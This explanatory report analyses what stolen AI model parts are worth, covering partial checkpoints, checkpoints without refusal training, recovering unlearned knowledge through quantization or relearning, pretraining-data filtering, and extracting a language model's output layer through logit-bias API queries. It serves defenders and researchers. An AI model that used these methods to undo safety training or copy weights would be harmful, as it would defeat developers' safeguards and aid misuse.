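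A thief doesn't need the finished model to find a steering vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed vectors from OLMo 3 7B when it was 0.22% of the way through pretraining, and some of them could steer the final version. But using the vector still requires the final version, and anyone who has that can compute the vector from it.

Vectors that were expensive to train are an exception. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* used 2,048 attempts in each training step, 16 for each of 128 problems. A program can check mathematics answers almost for free. But if checking each attempt took a laboratory experiment or hours on a simulated network, a stolen vector could save its holder a lot of time and money.

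The other exception is a vector trained on secret data, which may include the outputs of a secret model. Someone who has the public base model but not the data can't repeat the training. Different vectors can have similar effects, however. When Wang and colleagues repeated their training with different random starting points, for example, the resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions. A thief may therefore find another vector that works as well, but can't count on it without suitable data. A company that steers an open-weight model with a privately trained vector should guard that vector as carefully as a private adapter.

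## How complete must training be before a checkpoint is worth stealing?

Adapters and steering vectors do nothing without a model, whereas a checkpoint is a whole model that a thief can run at once. If its training is incomplete, the thief also needs the data, computing power and skill to finish it. Finished open-weight models are free, so an unfinished checkpoint is worth stealing only if the thief has the resources to train it until it outperforms them.

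### What a training run leaves behind

| When the developer saves it | What the checkpoint has | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | Grammar and common facts | Almost everything |
| Late in pretraining | Most of its general knowledge | Learning-rate decay and all later stages |
| After learning-rate decay | Similar knowledge, fewer errors | Mid-training and all later stages |
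| After mid-training | Better mathematics, code and tool use | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| After fine-tuning | Reliable answers to instructions, and usually refusals | Reinforcement learning |

Learning-rate decay has its own row because it changes a model more than the amount of text involved would suggest. A high learning rate keeps the weights shifting with each batch of text, and lowering it, often during mid-training, lets them settle.

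A checkpoint meant for restarting a run also contains the optimizer's state. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients (the changes that would reduce the model's errors) and another of their squares. For a model with a trillion weights, these averages take up 8 TB at 32 bits each, in addition to the 2 TB for the weights at 16 bits.

The optimizer state lets training resume smoothly, but a thief doesn't need it, because the starting values of its running averages soon stop mattering. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model with 7.4 billion weights from China's Zhongguancun Academy. Its main optimizer, Muon, keeps 90% of the old average at each update, so after 50 updates only 0.5% of the original average is left (0.9^50). Those 50 updates cover about 630 million tokens, or 0.015% of the model's pretraining. Adam's average of squared gradients can take a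 few thousand updates to rebuild, which is still a small part of a long run. A defender who caps outgoing data should therefore base the cap on the size of the weights alone.

### What a scaling law predicts

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

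L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published graph and found that the original constants fitted it poorly. The program that fitted them had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

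L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their predictions, has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives these losses:

- all 1.4 trillion tokens: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974
- half of them: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0969 = 1.996
- a tenth of them: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.1746 = 2.073.

By this formula, a model stolen halfway through pretraining predicts text nearly as well as the finished one. Halving the training raises the loss by 1.1%, which lowers the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token by about 2%. With a tenth of the training, that probability falls by about 9%. The original constants give a 1.6% rise in loss for half the training, so the correction matters little here.

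The exact figures are unreliable. The formula was fitted to models with at most about 16 billion weights, so applying it to Chinchilla is an extrapolation. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs. Versions of the formula that fitted the same runs equally well gave estimates that differed by a factor of 14 to 146 for the computing power a far larger model would need to reach a given loss.

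### Why a half-trained checkpoint is worse than that

The formula also underestimates the loss of a checkpoint copied partway through a run. It gives the loss at the end of a run planned for D tokens, when the learning rate has fallen on schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a longer run has a higher loss at the same token count, because its learning rate is still high. A model copied halfway through Chinchilla's training would therefore have a loss above the 1.996 that the formula gives.

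In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects ability. They trained small models on 20 and 40 billion tokens and compared them with checkpoints taken after the same amount of text in a 160-billion-token run. They then gave all the models the same fine-tuning on 100,000 examples. The general score is from before fine-tuning. The mathematics columns give the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, for the two easiest levels of the MATH collection.

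| Model | General tests | MATH level 1 | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete run | 46.43 | 17.85 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion tokens, cut from the longer run | 46.07 | 11.44 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion tokens, complete run | 49.38 | 17.96 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion tokens, cut from the longer run | 49.06 | 9.38 | 8.72 |

At 40 billion tokens, the cut checkpoint was only 0.3 points behind on general tests but solved about half as many level 1 problems. None of these models solved more than 3.4% of the problems on a single attempt, so the size of the gap may not carry over to models that are stronger at mathematics. Someone with a cut checkpoint could also train it on a modest amount of good text while lowering the learning rate. That should repair some of the damage, though Qi and colleagues didn't test it.

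For runs that do finish, more pretraining brings diminishing gains. In the same study, models with 1 billion weights went through identical later training after different amounts of pretraining. Each model answered each mathematics question 16 times, and its most common answer was scored. Accuracy was 8% after 20 billion tokens of pretraining, 15% after 80 billion and 17% after 320 billion. On some tests outside mathematics, scores fell once pretraining went past 160 billion tokens.

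### Some abilities arrive late

*ZGCM-1* tested 54 pretraining checkpoints without fine-tuning. Each score below is an average over five neighboring checkpoints. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems.

| Test | Start | 1.0 trillion tokens | 2.5 trillion | End (4.2 trillion) | Share of the gain by 2.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11.5 | 38.6 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 96% |
| MMLU | 26.4 | 48.3 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 92% |
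| HumanEval | 13.7 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 43.5 | 76% |

After 60% of pretraining, the model had nearly all the general knowledge and school mathematics it would get from pretraining but was still improving at programming. The tests other than MMLU used at most 200 questions each, so small differences in their scores may be noise.

A checkpoint's current score can badly understate how well it would perform after further training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and gave each one 500 steps of reinforcement learning on generated arithmetic problems. A checkpoint from 34 billion tokens into pretraining gained 0.4 points on average. The final pretraining checkpoint, at 3.9 trillion tokens, started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. The amount of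 pretraining needed also depended on the task. With 12% of pretraining done, reinforcement learning could bring the model to 97.5% on looking up invented facts, but only to 8.5% on arithmetic. A defender who ranks checkpoints by their current scores could therefore leave a valuable one poorly guarded.

Pretraining can help even on tasks that look little like ordinary text. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) trained models to find the next step of a logical proof without writing out their reasoning. With equal computing power for this training, a pretrained model with 1.4 billion weights learned to look 63 steps ahead, while one that started from random weights learned to look 23 steps ahead.

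### What mid-training adds

*ZGCM-1* gave successive checkpoints the same short fine-tuning before testing them, to track what each could become. Mid-training used 600 billion tokens, about a seventh as many as pretraining.

| Test, after short fine-tuning | End of pretraining | End of mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 35.8 | 74.1 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 43.3 | 73.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 29.6 | 72.6 |
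| MMLU | 44.2 | 72.6 |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the last checkpoint went through the fine-tuning data three times and the others twice. Checkpoints from the end of pretraining scored 59.5 on MMLU when the developers tested them directly, but 44.2 after the short fine-tuning, so either the two tests differ or the fine-tuning masked some of the model's knowledge. Part of the gain from mid-training may therefore be that a short fine-tuning works better on the model afterward, and a thief who fine-tuned the earlier checkpoint for longer might get better results. Longer fine-tuning does help after mid-training, since the released model scores 97.1 on MATH-500.

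Qi and colleagues also found that the results of later training depended on earlier pretraining in their small models. After the same fine-tuning, a model given 50 billion tokens of extra pretraining, mostly on mathematics, solved 21% of school problems, while one without it solved 6%. Without the extra pretraining, adding reinforcement learning to fine-tuning sometimes made the model worse.

The ability to work as an agent also seems to depend heavily on the middle of training. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of a 30-billion-weight model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. Unfinished models don't reliably follow instructions, so each attempt began with another model's first three steps, which didn't reveal the solution. The test program also gave a hint if a model repeated itself or submitted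 its work without changing any code.

After general pretraining and learning-rate decay, the model fixed 10.15% of the bugs. In the next stage, the developers added records of agents at work and trained the model on longer texts, and the score rose to 27.30%. They made both changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Two further stages with even longer texts raised the score only to 30.65%. Much of the improvement would not have shown up on ordinary benchmarks. In the last third of the stage that introduced agent records, the bug-fixing score rose by 4.35 points, while the average score on those benchmarks rose by 0.09.

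Qin and colleagues also compared two other models before and after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Model | Unfinished, one attempt | Unfinished, any of eight attempts | Finished, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 56.2 | 49.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 59.4 | 74.0 |

The finished models used a different test program without the three borrowed steps, so the gaps between finished and unfinished models are only a rough guide. Much of what the unfinished models lacked looks more like readiness than skill. The unfinished MiMo explicitly submitted a solution in 27% of attempts, compared with 89% for the finished one, and it revised its code half as often after a failed test. Someone who can tell whether an attempt worked could make up for some of this by trying again. Retrying is easy when looking for flaws in a copy of a program, but riskier on a monitored network.

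None of these experiments measured a dangerous capability. If dangerous capabilities develop in the same order, a checkpoint from late in pretraining would already have most of the biological knowledge the model will get from general text, but its ability to carry out a long cyberattack would still be weak. Checkpoints from after mid-training would be the first to have both the biological knowledge and a stronger ability to carry out such an attack.

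### What finishing costs

For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, the training after pretraining took little compute compared with pretraining itself. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers ran 512 processors for about 198 hours to train a first version, R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 processor-hours.

512 × 198 + 512 × 80 + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 processor-hours

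Training R1 from DeepSeek-V3's base model cost about $295,000 at $2 per processor-hour. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million processor-hours for training V3, or about $5.6 million at the same rate. Someone who already had the base model would have needed only about 5% of the total computing time to produce R1.

Mid-training a small model is also affordable. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so ZGCM-1's mid-training took roughly 2.7 × 10^22 operations. At the speeds its developers report for short and long texts, that is 13,000 to 36,000 processor-hours, or $25,000 to $73,000. By the same method, pretraining would cost about $176,000. The team has published its data and training code, so a thief wouldn't have to invent a training method for a model of this kind.

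Training for a single purpose can cost even less. In two recent projects, reinforcement learning took most of the processor time. *Glasseek* (2026) turned Qwen3.5-9B into a web-search agent for about $3,600, using 240 processor-hours of fine-tuning and 1,536 of reinforcement learning. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) adapted two models to Cantonese. Continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training took 327 processor-hours combined, while the main reinforcement-learning stage took 1,697, or 2,472 including failed attempts. Most of the reinforcement-learning time was spent generating answers for the reward program to check.

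Finishing a frontier model probably costs far more, because developers have expanded reinforcement learning so much. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on it as generally small next to pretraining. A later SemiAnalysis article, *RL Environments and RL for Science*, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that further training of that model produced all the improvement over 18 months. Someone who had stolen only the base model would have had none of those gains.

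The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* likewise describes a shift from larger pretraining runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning on an existing model. Scale AI, which supplies training data to several leading developers, told Kantrowitz that it now works mostly on reinforcement learning (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026). Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed using more computing power for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. This is a second-hand account on a company blog and covers only one model.

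If reinforcement learning costs as much as everything before it, stealing the base model saves half of the computing cost, compared with about 95% for R1. The thief would also need the practice tasks and the programs that grade the answers, which may be harder to get than processors. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that developers spend most of their R&D computing budget on experiments and other work outside the final run, and a thief who doesn't know the method would have to repeat some of that work. Epoch AI also assumes that reinforcement learning uses only 5% to 20% of a processor's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining, so the same amount of computation takes more processor time.

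As reinforcement learning makes up more of training, early checkpoints therefore become less valuable and late ones more valuable. The weights of early and late checkpoints can still differ very little, as with the tiny adapters trained on mathematics, so a thief who already has the base model may need to copy very little more. A thief also doesn't have to match the finished model at everything. Training for one kind of misuse could cost much less than the developer's full program if the thief can check the results automatically, which is easier for software attacks than for biology.

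### Checkpoints without safety training

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning. ZGCM-1's developers, for example, removed needless refusals from its fine-tuning data but kept those essential for safety. A checkpoint from before this stage hasn't been trained this way, so whoever holds it can teach it to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse.

How much a checkpoint from before refusal training helps a thief depends on what else the thief could get. It has a large advantage over API access to the released model, because the developer can also monitor API requests and block answers. Its advantage over the finished weights is smaller, because a thief who has those can often reverse the refusal training. The earlier checkpoint saves that step but may lack abilities that the finished model has. No experiment described here compares the earlier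 checkpoint with the finished model on dangerous tasks.

The most dangerous checkpoint would be one that has finished its ability training but has had no safety training. A thief would need only the hardware to run it. Some developers make such models on purpose to test for dangerous capabilities, because refusals can mask what a model is able to do. A developer can also create one by accident if refusal training comes last, since the checkpoint just before it is a nearly finished model without safeguards. If refusal training comes before reinforcement learning, as in ZGCM-1's pipeline, every checkpoint with the gains from reinforcement learning has also had refusal training. Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data would affect every checkpoint.

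## Can removed knowledge be recovered from a cleaned model?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves its dangerous knowledge in the weights. A developer who wants to share a model, or fears losing control of it, can try to remove the knowledge instead. Filtering removes dangerous material from the data before the model is trained. Unlearning further trains a model that has already learned the material, so that it loses that knowledge. Unlearning usually takes much less compute, because the developer doesn't have to repeat the original training.

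A cleaned model has all its weights but is supposed to lack one ability. Whether it is safe to share depends on what someone who has it would need to add to restore that ability.

### Unlearning and relearning

A developer who uses unlearning needs examples of the knowledge to remove, called the forget set, and of the knowledge to keep, called the retain set. A simple method adjusts the weights to reduce

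loss on the retain set − loss on the forget set.

One unlearning method makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, the text it is meant to forget, while keeping it good at predicting other text. Other methods train the model to treat every next token as equally likely when it reads the forget set, or push its activations in a random direction.

After unlearning, a model may fail every question about the forgotten subject yet still contain the knowledge. Researchers therefore test for relearning by training the model briefly on the subject and measuring how fast the ability returns. If it returns much faster than a model with no prior knowledge could learn it, the weights must still have contained much of the knowledge. By this test, most unlearning only suppresses knowledge and does not remove it.

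### How rounding restores knowledge

Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, can undo unlearning without any training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Developers keep the changes small to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so the changes are often smaller than one rounding step and can be erased by rounding.

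Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8, and unlearning moves another weight in the group from 0.43 to 0.41. The quantizer used in the paper divides the largest weight by 2^(N−1), where N is the number of bits, so the steps are 0.1 wide at 4 bits and 0.00625 wide at 8 bits.

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 0.43125 | 0.4125 |
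| Rounded to 4 bits | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The weight changes that removed the knowledge survive rounding to 8 bits but mostly disappear at 4 bits. The rounded cleaned model is then close to the rounded original but not identical, because some weights start near enough to a rounding boundary to cross it. With rounding steps of 0.1, a change of 0.02 would move about one weight in five across a boundary.

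In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues made a model unlearn the Harry Potter novels and scored how closely its continuations of passages matched the original text, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | n/a | 13.6 |
| Unlearned, nothing done to protect other knowledge | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
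| Unlearned while training on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Unlearned while matching the original's outputs on the retain set | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |

The model in the third row resisted rounding only because unlearning had ruined it, as it also scored zero on questions about the retain set. Zhang and colleagues report that, with the methods that protected other knowledge, models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. GPTQ and AWQ, which round more carefully, gave similar results.

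Someone who rounds the model only to save memory could therefore restore the knowledge by accident. A developer can check for this by testing rounded versions before releasing the model. If the developer releases only a 4-bit model, testing that exact version should reveal any knowledge that rounding restored, though it might not reveal what relearning could recover.

The same paper proposes a fix called SURE, which makes larger changes but only in the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten subject. Adding SURE to the method in the last row of the table lowered the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the score of a model never trained on the novels. But the results depended heavily on the settings. Adding SURE to another unlearning method lowered the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2. Rounding doesn't erase the larger changes, but they make it harder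 to protect the model's other knowledge.

### Where the suppressed knowledge sits

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to behave as if it had never learned something removes the underlying knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities until the two behaved almost identically on both languages. When they later trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

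A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. All three models behaved alike before this test, so the difference in how fast they learned had to come from their weights. The formerly bilingual model's weights still contained much of its Korean, although its outputs no longer showed it.

This suggests a way to remove knowledge more thoroughly. A developer can apply ordinary unlearning, train a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs (a process called distillation), and release only the fresh model. Lee and colleagues found that the fresh models resisted relearning far better than the unlearned models they had copied, and in some cases almost as well as models trained on filtered data. The fresh models learned from the full probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than the text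 an API usually returns, yet they picked up little of the suppressed ability. Theft of an unlearned model's weights is therefore a much bigger risk than copying of its answers.

A fresh model should resist rounding too, because it has no old weights for rounding to return to. The drawback is the cost of training it. Lee and colleagues reduced this by damaging the unlearned model instead of starting over:

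new starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random numbers.

At α = 0 the model is unchanged. A larger α erases more of the old weights, and β sets the size of the random numbers. Distillation then repairs the model's general abilities. At its strongest setting, the method made the model as resistant to recovery as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computing power. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

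Those results come from models with about 100 million weights and simple subjects, such as Korean and multiplication. Lee and colleagues also tried a weaker version of the method on Gemma 2 2B, using questions related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. This version slowed relearning in both subjects but lowered the model's score on general knowledge by nearly 5% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining did.

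### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, reports the most direct test of filtering a dangerous subject out of training data. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and left text about potentially dangerous biology out of the data for some of them.

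Their filter works in two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list and flags any document that contains at least two. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents contain fewer, and the filter keeps them without further checks. A small language model then reads the flagged documents and estimates whether each one concerns the dangerous subject or is ordinary biology. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the experiments, the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they dropped every flagged document from pretraining and used the second stage only on some models' mid-training data.

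The researchers measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about the same as guessing on that version, and filtering caused no visible loss in unrelated subjects.

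The filtered models also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, whereas earlier safeguards added after training typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated text didn't raise the filtered models' scores either, though it quickly weakened circuit breaking, a leading method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects. One attack, which changed the filtered models' activations much as a steering vector does, did raise their multiple-choice scores, but not their scores on the version without visible choices. The models may therefore have become better at guessing without recovering any facts.

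O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much training, about 0.05% of what the models had already received. Anyone able to do a hundred steps could probably do thousands. They expect good data to be the harder part to get, and note that the WMDP questions and their accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to make. Someone with an unlearned model may need only a rounding program or a short training run to recover the knowledge, but someone with a filtered model needs the missing documents and the means to train the model on them.

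### Supplying the facts in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned in training if the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no tested combination of defenses withstood further training and the abstract together.

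How much this matters depends on the kind of help a person needs. Someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so a model that only repeats the answer adds little. A model that can combine many papers and work out what to do next could add much more. This experiment doesn't test that kind of help, because its questions were easy for anyone with the abstract. WMDP-Bio doesn't either, because it measures factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a plan.

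These experiments also do not show whether filtering works as well for larger models. The 6.9-billion-weight models were weak even for their size, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio. A more capable model might learn a fact from the few mentions that a filter misses, or infer it from ordinary biology. It could also make better use of documents in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues leave the effect of scale to future work. They also note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data but have not given enough detail to judge how well it worked.

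### A much larger model that kept its hacking skill

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested data removal on a far larger model, but for a skill instead of facts. In October 2026, it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of the 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. The model became better at hacking as this training increased. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security material in its mid-training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both before the release but kept general programming tasks.

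Moonshot then gave its models recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and counted how many they could exploit within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
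| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The version trained with the security data scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, and the released model scored 47.7 points higher. The released model therefore kept 83% of the improvement (a gap recovered of 0.83).

Allowing three attempts may make the loss look smaller than it is. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. That drop would matter mainly to an attacker who can't retry.

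These results come from Moonshot's own test, so they can't be compared directly with outside measurements. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, which has a different set of tasks.

### Why skills may be harder to remove than facts

A specific fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, and a model trained without them can't easily work it out. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why filtering training data works for scientific knowledge but not reliably for broad tendencies, such as writing toxic text.

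Exploiting a software flaw also requires some specialist facts, but much of the work is reading code, testing ideas and fixing what fails. A model can learn all of this from ordinary programming examples. A developer who removed every example that helped with hacking would also remove much of what makes the model useful to programmers.

Kimi K3's low score complicates this explanation. The model was already close to the frontier in general programming but solved only a third of Moonshot's hacking tasks, so general ability alone was not enough. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned largely from the answers of Anthropic's Claude, which include few advanced attacks because Anthropic blocks such requests. If so, specialized data matters a lot. But K3.1 Pro reached 81% after Moonshot removed the security data it could identify. Either the additional general training taught most of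 the skill, or Moonshot missed some relevant material.

The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* is also uneven, because Moonshot removed data only from later training, while *Deep Ignorance* filtered it from the beginning. Whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in pretraining was still in its weights. The Kimi results therefore can't rule out that filtering security material out of pretraining would weaken a model's hacking ability more.

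Some skills seem removable. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the best unlearning method left a small model with 80% accuracy at addition and subtraction but only 1.3% at multiplication and division. A fresh copy of that model was also slow to relearn multiplication and division. But a more capable model might work out multiplication from repeated addition, much as K3.1 Pro may have worked out attacks from ordinary programming. The same could apply to biology if planning and correcting experiments, which general science also teaches, is harder than recalling facts.

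A modest reduction can still affect what a release adds to the tools already available. When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, it said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). By Moonshot's own count, the removal took K3.1 Pro from 4.8 points above DeepSeek's open-weight model to 4.7 points below it. That comparison covers the model as released, but anyone who downloads the weights can train it further on security tasks. The version that scored 90.5% suggests how much ability such training could add.

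## Which parameters can be computed from API answers?

A model's answers depend on its weights, so every answer contains some information about them. For a simple model, a customer can use the answers to set up equations and solve for the weights exactly. For a large language model, published attacks of this kind have recovered an incomplete version of one layer, which can't produce text without the rest of the model. These attacks work much better on a small private model that its owner built on a public one.

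### Solving for the weights of simple models

Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, gives the probability p that an input x belongs to a category:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wx + b))).

This rearranges to log(p/(1 − p)) = wx + b, which is linear in the weights w and b. Suppose an API returns p = 0.269 for x = 0 and p = 0.731 for x = 1. Then b = −1 and w + b = 1, so w = 2. If the input has d numbers, the model has d + 1 weights, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them.

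In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's machine-learning service. They copied a digit-recognition model with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input they tried. When an API returned only the category, without a probability, they used other attacks that needed up to 100 times as many queries. The resulting copies still matched several kinds of model on over 99% of possible inputs.

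In a neural network, the equations are no longer linear. Most attacks on neural networks rely on the bend at zero in the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a network computes 3 × ReLU(2x − 4) + 1. Its output is flat until x = 2 and then rises by 6 for each unit of x. An attacker can compute the ratio 4/2 from the position of the bend and the product 3 × 2 from the change in slope. This is enough to build an equivalent network, though not to separate the 3 from the 2. In a deeper network, the attacker can then use the first layer's weights to compute that layer's outputs, look for bends that come from the second layer, and continue layer by layer.

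*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) reports that this approach worked on a network with 1.2 million weights. Deeper networks are harder to extract. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) studied attackers who see only the final category. Some neurons in deep networks almost never switch off, so the attacker doesn't find the bend that would reveal their weights. The number of queries needed to see such a neuron switch grew exponentially with depth. Ito and colleagues partly solved this by working out the missing weights from bends in the next layer.

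Language models mostly use smooth functions, such as GELU and SiLU, which have no sharp bends. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) used the curvature of the outputs instead. They attacked one block of a small image model with 8,193 queries and recovered the directions of its first-layer weights with an average cosine similarity above 0.91. They then fitted the block's remaining weights with more queries and replaced the original block with the copy. The model gave the same answer as before on over 92% of images.

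But their attacker chose the numbers that entered the block and saw the numbers that came out, which ordinary API customers can't do. A company that splits a model between machines might expose a block to this kind of access. The method needs at least 2d² + 1 queries for a block with d inputs. Hasan and Vassilev's figure corresponds to d = 64. At d = 8,192, the width of Llama 3 70B, the method would need at least 134 million queries per block.

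### The last layer of a language model

The last layer is easier to attack because it is linear. Everything before it turns the prompt into a hidden vector of h numbers. The model multiplies this vector by an output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W × hidden vector.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this structure to recover weights from commercial language models for the first time. Their attack has three steps:

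1. Collect the logits for more than h different prompts.
2. Put them side by side in a matrix Q and count its independent directions. The count is h.
3. Factor Q to obtain W × G, where G is an unknown matrix with h rows and h columns.

Here is an example with h = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. The attacker sees only the last three columns.

| Token | True row of W | Prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (5, 5) |
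|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| blue | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| green | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| gray | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The third column of logits is twice the first plus the second, so it adds no new direction, and neither would any further prompt. An attacker can detect this from the singular values of Q, which measure how far the data extends in each independent direction. Here they are 15.1, 3.3 and 0. Two are above zero, so h = 2. In a real model, rounding errors make the remaining values tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop.

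The first two columns give a version of W with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). These are the true rows multiplied by a matrix G that depends on the hidden vectors. Some relationships between rows are the same in both versions. For example, the row for "green" is the sum of the rows for "red" and "blue". But the attacker doesn't know the hidden vectors, so they can't undo G. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can determine W exactly from the logits of a standard language model, because changes to the earlier layers can cancel out a change in W.

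Commercial APIs didn't return all the logits, but some returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of any tokens they chose, for example to block certain words. An attacker could use a large bias to move unlikely tokens into the top five, then read their log probabilities and subtract the bias. By repeating this for the rest of the vocabulary, the attacker could reconstruct every logit, up to a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities.

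### What it recovered from OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave the team permission to attack five of its models and confirmed that all five sizes were correct.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
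| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

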